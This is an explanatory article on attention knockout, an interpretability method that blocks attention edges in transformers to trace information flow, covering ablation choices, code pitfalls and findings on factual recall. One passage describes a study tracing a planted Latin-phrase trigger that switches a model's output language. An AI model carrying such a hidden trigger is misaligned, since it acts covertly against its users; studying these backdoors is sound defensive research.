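# Attention knockout: what blocking attention reveals about information flow in transformers, and when it misleads

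## How does information move inside a transformer?

Attention knockout is an experiment on a trained transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. The experimenter blocks chosen positions in a text from drawing on other chosen positions, reruns the model on the same text, and takes the change in the output as evidence of where information travels inside the network. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method under that name to study how a language model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Interpreting the result requires some knowledge of what the blocked part normally does and what the rest of the network can do without it.

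### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, the two models Geva and colleagues studied, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. For simplicity, we treat "Beats Music is owned by" as five tokens, one per word, though a real tokeniser may cut it differently. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes the five vectors through a stack of layers (48 in the version of GPT-2 they used, 28 in GPT-J). Each layer has an attention part and a small feed-forward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

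Both parts compute an update and add it to the vector already there. Write $x_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ for the attention update and $m_i^{\ell}$ for the MLP update. Then

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}.$$

This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier layers wrote. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Each position has its own stream, so the example sentence has five.

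The MLP works on one stream at a time. Leaving out normalisation, its update is

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F\,\sigma\big(W_I\,(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\big),$$

where $W_I$ and $W_F$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Everything on the right-hand side belongs to position $i$. An MLP at "Music" can therefore turn what is already in that stream into something more useful, such as facts about the company, but it cannot fetch anything from "Beats".

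Attention is the only module in a transformer that communicates information between positions, as Geva and colleagues note, so whatever the model uses at "by" about "Beats Music" must have come through attention. The case for knockouts starts from this fact. Elhage and colleagues make the same point with a transformer that has no layers. It has only the current token as input, so the best it can do at "by" is reproduce how often each word follows "by".

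### Attention, with numbers

An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel. Each head computes three vectors from the stream at every position: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query position does the attending and receives information from the key position. (Papers also call the two "source" and "target", but which is which varies between papers.) An attention edge is the link from one query position to one key position in one head at one layer.

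For each edge the head computes an attention score, a single number:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. A softmax then converts the scores of one query position into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{t \le i} e^{s_{it}}}.$$

Finally, the head takes the weighted sum of the value vectors and multiplies it by an output matrix, giving $W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$. The layer adds this result to the stream at the query position.

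Suppose the text had only three tokens, "Music", "owned" and "by", and take "by" as the query position. Let $d_k = 4$, and let the dot products of the query at "by" with the three keys be 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives these scores and weights:

| Key position | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (3, 0) | (2.00, 0) |
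| owned | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.49) |
| by | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |

The weighted sum is (2.09, 0.58), and most of it comes from "Music". The scores and weights determine which positions the head draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable.

The sums above run only over $j \le i$ because of the causal mask. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so no position may use information from later tokens. The mask adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, and since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, those positions get a weight of exactly zero. Attention knockout uses the same method to block edges that the mask leaves open. In the example sentence, "Beats" can receive nothing from "Music", and "Music" is the first position where the whole name is available. Only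 "by", the readout position from which the model's answer comes, can draw on all five tokens.

Every head has its own matrices, so one head at "by" may draw mainly on "Music" while another draws on "owned". Textbooks usually describe joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding up the outputs, so it makes sense to talk about removing a single head.

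Many recent models don't fit this description. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines several hybrids, including Qwen3.5, which has one softmax attention layer after every three layers of linear attention, a mechanism that needs less compute and has no softmax. The 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H has four softmax attention layers and 24 layers of Mamba-2, a recurrent design. These other layers also carry information between positions, so blocking softmax edges in a hybrid blocks only some of the paths. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in such hybrids, linear attention builds the query and softmax attention performs the lookup. The residual stream is changing too. *GHC* (2026) calls the simple running sum the backbone of modern language models, but it belongs to a line of work that splits the stream into several parallel ones. *DeepSeek-V4*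 (2026) reports a production model that uses a version of that design.

### From the last vector to an answer

Modern transformers normalise a stream before each attention or MLP part reads it, and once more before the output. In the original form, layer normalisation, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that newer models such as Llama 2 use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

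$$\text{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}\,G, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2},$$

with $G$ a learned scaling and $d$ the number of entries.

Normalisation matters for any experiment that removes something, because it rescales what remains. For example, if one head writes the 3 in a stream (3, 4) and another writes the 4, RMSNorm (ignoring $G$) turns the stream into (0.85, 1.13). Without the second head's contribution, the stream is (3, 0), which RMSNorm turns into (1.41, 0). The first head's contribution is now two thirds larger after normalisation, even though the head still writes 3.

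At the readout position, the model multiplies the normalised final vector by an unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax over the logits gives the next-token probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLPs if the scale $\sigma(z)$ is held fixed.

Experimenters often summarise the output by the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. If "Apple" has a logit of 14 and "Sony" 11, the difference is 3, and the model gives "Apple" $e^3 \approx 20$ times the probability of "Sony". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most when several disagree. It cancels out the effect of components that raise all company names equally, and it is close to linear in the residual stream.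 Probability is not linear, and by their account adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. But the difference can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, so it helps to look at the two logits separately as well.

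### Why attention weights are not enough

Attention weights are easy to extract and visualize, but they show only where a head attends, not whether the output depends on the information the head retrieves there. A large weight from "by" to "Music" therefore doesn't prove that the answer depends on "Music".

Attention weights are an incomplete measure of information flow because, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, they leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. If the value vector at "Music" in the three-token example had been (0.03, 0), the head would still have given "Music" two thirds of its attention but received almost nothing from it. Most of the result would have come from "owned", which had a weight of 0.24. By the middle layers, the stream at "Music" also contains information that earlier heads moved there from "Beats", so the weight on that position doesn't measure attention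 to the word "Music" alone. Later layers may also erase the head's output or leave it unused.

In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested recurrent text models with a single attention mechanism. Across their datasets, the average rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of word importance ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They could also swap in very different weights without changing the prediction. In one negative film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the model's output at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the swaps. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched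 for new ones for each text, which does not show that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can still offer an explanation, even if it is not the only one. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, pointed out that the debate had mostly featured simple recurrent classifiers, so its results do not automatically carry over to transformers.

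Evidence from transformers points the same way, however. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a model trained on a number-theory task, with input positions indexed by whole numbers. The position for 31 had the largest causal effect on the output but received almost no attention, while the position for 11, one of the two most attended, was not among the ten with the largest effects. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. This raised the attention on those tokens by 16–24%, but they saw no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or a small Llama model. The test is weaker than it sounds because they confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, whereas they reported the lack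 of effect at distances of 40 to 90.

### Changing one part and measuring the output

Researchers can also go beyond observation with a causal intervention, in which they hold the input fixed, change one internal part, let the model finish its computation, and measure the output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside neural networks, into methods that observe and methods that intervene. The notation for interventions comes from the statistics of cause and effect. If $Y(x)$ is the output on input $x$, then $Y(x \mid \text{do}(Z = z'))$ is the output on the same input after the experimenter has forced the internal quantity $Z$ to the value $z'$. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) observes that neural networks suit interventions unusually well, because the experimenter knows every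 connection, can read every value and can repeat the run at will. It is harder to work out what the internal quantities mean.

Ablation is the intervention that removes a component's output by putting something else in its place. Let $A(x)$ be the output of some head on "Beats Music is owned by". Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the average of $A$ over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses $A(x')$, the head's output on another input $x'$ drawn at random. (Activation patching, in which the experimenter chooses the other input on purpose, is a close relative.)

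The choice of replacement value can change the answer considerably. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may never have received a zero from that head in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which cuts models down to the parts that one task needs, had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation to preserve performance. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish the harm from deletion, which is the loss of the information the component carried, from the harm from spoofing, in which the replacement gives later layers misleading or incoherent information.

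To estimate how much of the measured damage is spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that damages the model least. They tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% of the damage of zero ablation, 33% of the damage of mean ablation and 18% of the damage of resample ablation. All four replacements delete the same information, so the excess must be spoofing, which makes up nearly nine tenths of the measured effect for zero ablation. The ordinary methods sometimes agree more closely. *Successor Heads* (2023), which studied heads that step from one item of a sequence to the next, got much the same results from mean and resample ablation.

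An intervention can reach the output by more than one route. The total effect of a component is the change in the output when everything downstream recomputes in response to the intervention. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original value, so that only the component's own contribution to the final sum differs. McGrath and colleagues point out that only components at the readout position can have a direct effect, because anything elsewhere must pass through at least one attention head to get there. A head that writes to the stream at "Music" can influence "Apple" only indirectly. (Path patching isolates one such route at a time.)

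Interventions can also test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back in a run where the behaviour had failed. Heimersheim and Nanda use simple logic gates to show that a component can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. If the model needs one head to bring the company's name to "by" and another to bring the relation "owned", each head is necessary but neither is sufficient. If two heads each bring enough to produce "Apple", either one is sufficient and neither is necessary, so ablating them one at a time will show no effect.

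## What is an attention knockout?

An attention knockout adds more blocked entries to the causal mask. Geva and colleagues define it for a query position $r$ and a key position $c$ that does not come after $r$. To stop $r$ from receiving anything from $c$ in layer $\ell+1$, the experimenter sets

$$M_{rc}^{\ell+1,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j = 1, \dots, H,$$

where $M^{\ell+1,j}$ is the matrix that head $j$ adds to its attention scores before the softmax. The value vector at $c$ then contributes nothing to position $r$ in that layer. The text, the model's parameters and the rest of the mask stay the same. The layer number is $\ell+1$ because that layer reads the streams as layer $\ell$ left them. (The paper gives the condition as $r \le c$, but this looks like a slip, since the causal mask already blocks every edge with $r < c$.)

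### The procedure

The experimenter first runs the unmodified model and records the probability $p$ of its answer. They then rerun the model on the same text once for each layer, blocking the edges in a window around that layer. In the pseudocode below, `queries` and `keys` are the chosen sets of positions, `k` is the width of the window (an odd number) and `L` is the number of layers.

```
p = probability of the answer in an unmodified run

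for centre = 1 to L:
    window = layers centre-(k-1)/2 to centre+(k-1)/2, cut off at 1 and L

    run the model on the same tokens; in each layer of the window,
    for each head:
        S = Q K^T / sqrt(d_k) + causal_mask
        S[i, j] = -infinity    for every i in queries and j in keys
        A = softmax of each row of S
        result = A V           # the rest of the layer runs as usual

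    p_blocked = probability of the same answer at the readout position
    effect[centre] = 100 * (p_blocked - p) / p
```

The last line is the relative change in the answer's probability:

$$\Delta = 100\% \times \frac{\tilde{p} - p}{p},$$

with $\tilde{p}$ the probability under the knockout. If blocking "by" from attending to "Beats Music" lowers the probability of "Apple" from 0.50 to 0.20, the effect is −60%. The scale is lopsided. No effect can be lower than −100%, but a rise from 0.05 to 0.50 counts as +900%.

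For each model, Geva and colleagues averaged this number over about 1,200 sentences that the model completed correctly without intervention. They scored only the first token of the answer, which can be part of a word, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

Every query position needs at least one unblocked key. If the code blocks a whole row, the softmax divides zero by zero. Some programs use a large negative number instead of minus infinity, which avoids the error but can hide the mistake. When every score in a row has the same large negative value, the weights are uniform, possibly even across later tokens that the causal mask should block.

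### Where information travels and where it is stored

A knockout tests whether the answer depends on information passing between two positions at particular layers. Geva and colleagues contrast this with causal tracing, in which the experimenter tries to locate information by corrupting the input and then finding internal states that bring back the original answer when restored.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) reports both kinds of experiment on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between answer options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model computes the option's score at a marker token in front of them. When the researchers moved each name onto another option's description, their fine-tuned version of Laya still picked the option with the right name, but now the wrong description, on 66.9% of 320 questions.

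They then copied internal states from a run with the original names into the run with the swapped names. On half of the questions, restoring the name tokens recovered 90% of the correct option's lost lead at layer 15, but only 17% at layer 20. Restoring the marker tokens recovered 4% at layer 12 and 90% at layer 16. The information was therefore at the names until about layer 15 and at the markers afterwards. The knockout showed that it moved through the markers' attention to their own names. When they blocked this attention in layers 14 to 17, the model followed the name on only 16.2% of the 320 questions.

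A knockout can show that information crosses an edge, but not where that information came from. If an early MLP adds the owner's name to the stream at "Music", and "by" reads it 15 layers later, the knockout detects only the reading. It also doesn't show that the edge alone would be enough to produce the answer. For this reason, *VLA-Trace* (2026), which applies knockouts to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, calls the method a necessity probe.

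### Choosing positions and heads

In separate runs, Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music"), the other words, and itself. Khan and colleagues chose which edges to block by the kind of token at each end and by whether both tokens belonged to the same option, which made it easy to add controls. In one control, they blocked the markers from attending to the question in layers 14 to 17. This changed how often the model followed the name by less than one percentage point, so the large effect of blocking the name edges did not come simply from cutting attention in those layers.

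It can also help to compare knockouts from nested sets of query positions. *Back to the Question* (2026) studied a model that answered a question about one image shown alongside several irrelevant ones. The study blocked attention to the irrelevant images from the readout position alone, then from all the text after the images, and finally from every position outside the irrelevant images. If the second knockout has a much larger effect than the first, information from those images is reaching the answer through other text tokens.

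The grouping should separate content from formatting. OpenVLA, one of the robot models in *VLA-Trace*, receives its instruction inside a fixed template with markers such as "In:" and "Out:". Blocking the whole prompt would mix the model's dependence on the instruction with its dependence on the template, so *VLA-Trace* puts the instruction and the template in separate groups. The other main model, π0.5, has no causal mask between image and text, so separating those two requires blocking attention in both directions.

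Papers differ in which position they call the "source" and which the "target", so it helps to check before copying a set-up. In the paper by Geva and colleagues, the source attends and the target supplies the information. In *Back to the Question* and in *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), a study of models that process sound and video, the source supplies the information.

Experimenters usually block the edge in every head, because several heads in a layer can carry the same information. They can also block one head at a time, but this may miss a route that many heads share. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, replacing the output of the most important head with an average changed how often the model followed the name by only 8.8 percentage points.

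### Choosing layers

*VLA-Trace* compares three ranges: a single layer, a window centred on a layer, and all layers at once. Blocking all layers shows whether the model needs the direct connection. If this does serious damage but blocking any single window does little, the information probably crosses at many layers. Serious damage from blocking a narrow window suggests a bottleneck. Windows are the most common choice because information can get around a single blocked layer. *Instruction Anchor* (2026), for example, uses three layers, while Geva and colleagues used nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

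The window of blocked layers can also grow. A forward cumulative knockout starts at the first layer and adds later ones, and a backward one starts at the last layer and adds earlier ones. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used both on a 32-layer model in which its developers had planted a trigger, a three-word Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. They blocked access to the phrase by zeroing its stored keys and values.

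In the forward direction, blocking attention in the first layer alone stopped the switch, and blocking more layers changed little. In the backward direction, blocking only the late layers had no effect, but the signal weakened gradually as the window grew back to layer 17. The forward test shows how early the model starts to depend on the phrase, and the backward test shows when it no longer has to attend to it.

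Plots from different papers need careful comparison because they label windows differently. Geva and colleagues plot a window at its middle layer, while *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) plots it at its first. For a nine-layer window, plotting at the first layer makes the same effect appear four layers earlier. Some papers also count layers from zero.

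### Prompt processing or generation

A language model processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, and stores every position's keys and values in a cache. It then generates its answer one token at a time, with each new token attending to the cache. The experimenter can block edges in either stage or both.

For a one-token answer, the knockout only needs to cover prefill, because the model predicts the answer at the last position of the prompt. *Back to the Question* uses multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers and applies its mask only during prefill. When answers are longer, a prefill-only knockout still lets each generated token attend to the blocked key positions, unless the code extends the mask to generation. A knockout applied only during generation starts after the prompt tokens have exchanged information.

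*VLA-Trace* uses this difference. It blocks text and images from attending to each other during prefill to test whether the model has to combine them before it acts. It also blocks the action tokens from attending to the image during generation to test whether the model still needs direct access to the image while it chooses a movement.

### Choosing the output measure

The relative change in probability suits one-token answers. For answers of several tokens, *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and averages the log probabilities. With $\bar{\ell}_0$ for the average before the knockout and $\bar{\ell}_m$ for the average after it, the effect is

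$$\Delta_{\%} = 100\% \times \frac{\bar{\ell}_m - \bar{\ell}_0}{|\bar{\ell}_0|}.$$

A negative value means the blocked region supported the answer, and a positive value means it worked against the answer. The paper warns that the size of the effect depends on how confident the model was before the knockout. Suppose a knockout lowers the average log probability by 0.5 in two models, from −0.1 to −0.6 in one and from −2.0 to −2.5 in the other. The formula gives −500% for the first and −25% for the second, even though the probability per token fell by about 39% in both.

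The logit difference avoids some problems of probabilities, and Kulumba and colleagues used a version that compares a set of French words with a set of English ones. Studies of whole tasks often count correct answers instead. A knockout meant to repair errors can also spoil right answers, so *Back to the Question* reports both recovery, the share of wrong answers corrected, and damage, the share of right answers spoiled. One of its masks, which prevented every image from attending to anything before it, corrected 10% of the wrong answers and spoiled 57% of the right ones.

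The effect of a knockout can also be measured in the model's internal vectors instead of its final output. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) trains a simple classifier for each layer to read from these vectors which object each part of an image belongs to. It then blocks attention to one class of objects and applies the same classifiers again. This shows at which layer the representation gets worse, but not whether the model's answer would change.

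### Other ways to weaken or remove an edge

Several related interventions change attention in slightly different ways. The table shows each one applied to the edge from "by" to "Music" in the three-token example, where the scores were 2, 1 and 0 and the value vectors were (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1).

| Intervention | Weights on "Music", "owned", "by" | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (2.09, 0.58) |
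| Knockout: score set to minus infinity | 0, 0.73, 0.27 | (0.27, 1.73) |
| Weight set to zero after the softmax | 0, 0.24, 0.09 | (0.09, 0.58) |
| Value vector set to zero | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (0.09, 0.58) |
| Cached key and value set to zero | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | (0.21, 1.36) |
| Score lowered by 0.69 | 0.50, 0.37, 0.13 | (1.63, 0.87) |
| Uniform weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (1.33, 1.00) |

In a knockout, the softmax spreads the blocked positions' weight over the unblocked ones, so the head also draws more on "owned" and "by". Setting the weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, so they no longer sum to one. Papers do not always distinguish the two methods. For instance, Endy and colleagues describe Geva and colleagues' original method as zeroing the attention weights, but its formula changes the mask.

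Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) introduced value zeroing in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. The method sets the value vector of the key position to zero in every head and leaves the queries and keys intact. They argued against removing the token's whole input vector because that would also change its query and key, and therefore the attention pattern. Geva and colleagues remark that value zeroing has the same blocking effect as a knockout. Both methods block the information from the chosen position, but they differ in what the head receives from the other positions, as the table shows.

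The two methods also differ in what they measure. Mohebbi and colleagues compare the vector at position $i$ at the end of the layer with the vector that position would have had without the value at position $j$. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses the cosine distance between the two vectors and scales the results to sum to one over the context. This gives a map for each layer of how much each position depends on each other position. The comparison covers the whole layer, including the MLP and the residual connection, but not what later layers do with the difference.

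Zeroing an entry in the key-value cache, as Kulumba and colleagues did, leaves the position in the softmax. A key of all zeros gives a score of 0, which in the example is as high as the score of "by", so 21% of the head's attention goes to a value of all zeros. Deleting the entry would match a knockout for later tokens, provided the remaining tokens keep their position numbers. Both changes affect every later query position that uses the cache, so they are less selective than blocking single edges.

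The interventions in the last two rows of the table weaken or replace the head's attention pattern without removing the edge. Subtracting a constant $b$ from a score multiplies that position's share relative to the others by $e^{-b}$, so $b = 0.69$ halves it. (Dangal and Shakya's experiment with function words added a constant instead.) Repeating the run with increasing values of $b$ shows whether the answer fades gradually or fails at some threshold. Uniform weights make the head attend equally to every position, so information from "Music" still gets through. This tests whether the pattern of attention matters, and a small effect does not show that the model can do without "Music".

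### Models without softmax attention

Mamba models have no attention scores to mask. Each layer keeps a running state $h$ that it updates at every token and then reads:

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i u_i, \qquad y_i = C_i h_i.$$

Here $u_i$ is the input at position $i$, $y_i$ is the output, and $A_i$ controls how much of the old state survives. Unrolling the recurrence shows how much an earlier position $j$ contributes to the output at $i$:

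$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \big(C_i\, A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\, B_j\big)\, u_j.$$

The factor in brackets acts as an attention weight. Endy and colleagues apply a knockout by setting it to zero for the chosen pair of positions. Mamba-2 layers are equivalent to a form of attention without a softmax, so they can zero an entry of that attention matrix directly. Neither method rescales the remaining entries, so both are closer to zeroing a weight after the softmax than to the original knockout.

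Endy and colleagues report that earlier work on Mamba-1 by Sharma and colleagues blocked a token from influencing all later tokens at once, partly because Mamba's layers also contain a convolution, which makes finer blocking harder. Endy and colleagues instead blocked individual pairs of tokens, as in a transformer.

The recurrence also permits an experiment with no direct counterpart in a transformer. Each feature of a Mamba layer loses earlier information at its own rate, and Endy and colleagues compared the slowest third of features with the fastest third. Removing the information that the slow features carried from the subject to the last token did about as much damage as removing it for all features, while removing it for the fast features did little.

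### Checking the code

A knockout that fails without an error looks like a knockout with no effect. The most common risk comes from fused kernels, which compute attention in a single optimised routine without storing the intermediate results. *Block Sparse Flash Attention* (2025) explains that the widely used FlashAttention-2 processes the scores in small blocks and never builds the full matrix. Code that tries to edit a stored matrix therefore has nothing to edit.

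The standard attention formula, given in *Fast and Exact Relative-Position Attention via Structure-Aware Kernels* (2026), includes the mask, so it is safer to block attention through the mask if the kernel accepts a custom one. Otherwise the experimenter can switch to a slower "eager" implementation, which computes the scores explicitly. *From Drop-off to Recovery* attaches a small function to each attention layer that sets the chosen scores to minus infinity before the softmax.

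Replacing the attention code can also alter the model by accident. To check for this, Khan and colleagues compared their eager implementation, run in 32-bit precision, with the stock model on 48 questions. The output scores differed by at most 0.00006, and the chosen answer was always the same. They also confirmed that each query position's attention weights still summed to one, and that overwriting a layer's states with their own values changed nothing.

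Those tests show that the harness leaves the model intact when it should. To check that it also blocks information, the experimenter can close every edge from one token to all other positions, in all heads and layers, and then replace that token with a different one. Only attention moves information between positions in a standard transformer, so if the output at the readout position changes, an edge is still open.

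## What have knockouts shown about language models?

### How models recall facts

Geva and colleagues took their sentences from CounterFact, a dataset in which each fact has a subject ("Beats Music"), a relation ("is owned by") and an attribute ("Apple"). They used 1,209 sentences for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

Blocking the last position from attending to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation before the subject.

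Word order could have produced this result, so Geva and colleagues separated the sentences that begin with the subject from the rest. Information from the subject moved at the same layers in both groups. Blocking attention to the relation hurt predictions more, and at more layers, when the relation came first. They attribute this to the models' dependence on the first token, whatever it is.

To find which position supplies the subject information, Geva and colleagues also blocked the prompt's last position from attending to all but one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction was usually preserved if the remaining token was the last one in the subject ("Music" in the example). If it was an earlier token, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50–100%.

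They also looked for the layer where the answer reaches the last position. At each layer, they took the attention update at that position and converted it into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as if it were the model's final vector. If the top-scoring token matched the model's eventual answer, they counted this as an extraction event. The table shows the share of sentences with an extraction event in at least one layer.

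| What the last position could attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Only the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Only itself and the last subject token | 44.4% | 34.8% |

In GPT-2 XL, leaving just two positions open preserved more extraction than leaving the whole subject open, which suggests that the critical information is at those two positions. In GPT-J, leaving the whole subject open preserved more, so the earlier subject tokens, or the first position that they often occupy, must also contribute something.

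From these and other experiments, Geva and colleagues concluded that recall has three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLPs add facts about the subject to the stream at the last subject token.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last position uses the relation to pick out the right attribute from the subject's stream.

### Which parts of this account rest on knockouts?

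The knockouts show when information from the relation and the subject reaches the last position. They also show that most of the subject's contribution comes from its last token, but not what the vectors contain. To find that out, Geva and colleagues projected the residual stream at the last subject token onto the vocabulary and examined the 50 top-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Tony". They compared the tokens with Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and found that the share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%.

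The evidence for the MLPs' role comes from ablation. Geva and colleagues set the MLP updates at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL. Doing this in the early layers reduced the share of related tokens at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention updates instead reduced it by less than 30%. This experiment measures the projected tokens, not the model's answer, and zero ablation can do damage beyond removing information.

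The third step combines both kinds of evidence. Blocking the subject lowers the extraction rate, but an extraction event is defined by a projection. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the projection of the subject's stream, so attention does more than copy the top-scoring token. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that projections are approximate, especially in early layers.

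It is harder to establish that the relation acts as a query. The relation arrives first, and extraction falls without it, but a model could produce similar results by adding two separate contributions, one that favours company names and one that favours anything linked to Beats Music.

### Other models and tasks

Endy and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mamba models, using 672 facts that all the models in their main comparison recalled correctly. Blocking the subject in the later middle layers lowered the answer's probability in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. They found the same pattern in three versions of Llama 3 and two of Mistral. The late transfer from the subject to the last position therefore occurs beyond GPT-style models, including in Mamba, which is not a transformer.

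GPT-2 depended on the relation most in the very early layers, but the Mamba models depended on it only in the later ones. The second step of the account above may still occur in Mamba, but the evidence doesn't show that it happens well before the third.

Some knockouts in Mamba-1 even raised the probability of the correct answer. When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's connection to itself across the final nine layers, the probability rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. They don't determine the cause. The connection may normally suppress the right answer, or the knockout may push the model into an unusual state that makes it overconfident.

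In mental arithmetic, the transfer can be much narrower. *All for One* (2025) studied sums such as A+B+C in Llama-3-8B by blocking the last token, one layer at a time, from attending to any earlier token except the marker that begins the text. Blocking layer 15 alone caused a large drop in accuracy on all the tasks, and blocking layer 16 affected all but two. A reduced version of the model, in which only these two layers carry information to the last token, kept 95% of its accuracy after the experimenters removed nearly 60 of their 64 heads.

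### When the answer is already in the prompt

Many applications give a language model retrieved documents along with the question, so it can read the answer instead of recalling it. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) tested how this changes the flow of information in Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion). For each of 1,209 factual queries, they used GPT-4 to write five short passages in which the answer appeared exactly once.

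Without the passages, blocking the last token from attending to the query's subject lowered the answer's probability by 95% in Llama-2 and by nearly 60% in Phi-2. With the passages, the same knockout lowered it by less than 5% in both models. Blocking attention to the answer in the passages lowered it by 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2.

Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the text and make little use of memory. The knockouts support a shift toward the text, but they don't show that the models have stopped drawing on memory. If the passage and the model's memory can each supply the answer, the model can still use one when the other is blocked. Testing this would require blocking both at once. Blocking the answer token also has only a modest effect, which leaves most of the probability unexplained. Other words in the passages may help, either because they hint at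 the answer or because they have already taken in information from it.

The sample prompt tells the model to complete the sentence using "the context information and not prior knowledge", so the experiment doesn't distinguish a general preference for retrieved text from compliance with that instruction.

### Finding the positions that hold intermediate results

Knockouts can also pick out positions for closer study. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, with six layers and one attention head per layer, to find paths through trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's connections, the goal and the root, and the model has to produce the path from root to goal. The model solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

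At the last position, the model works backwards from the goal, climbing one level per layer for up to five steps. For longer paths, it also climbs from other nodes at positions whose own tokens are no longer useful, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. The model then combines the partial paths at the last position.

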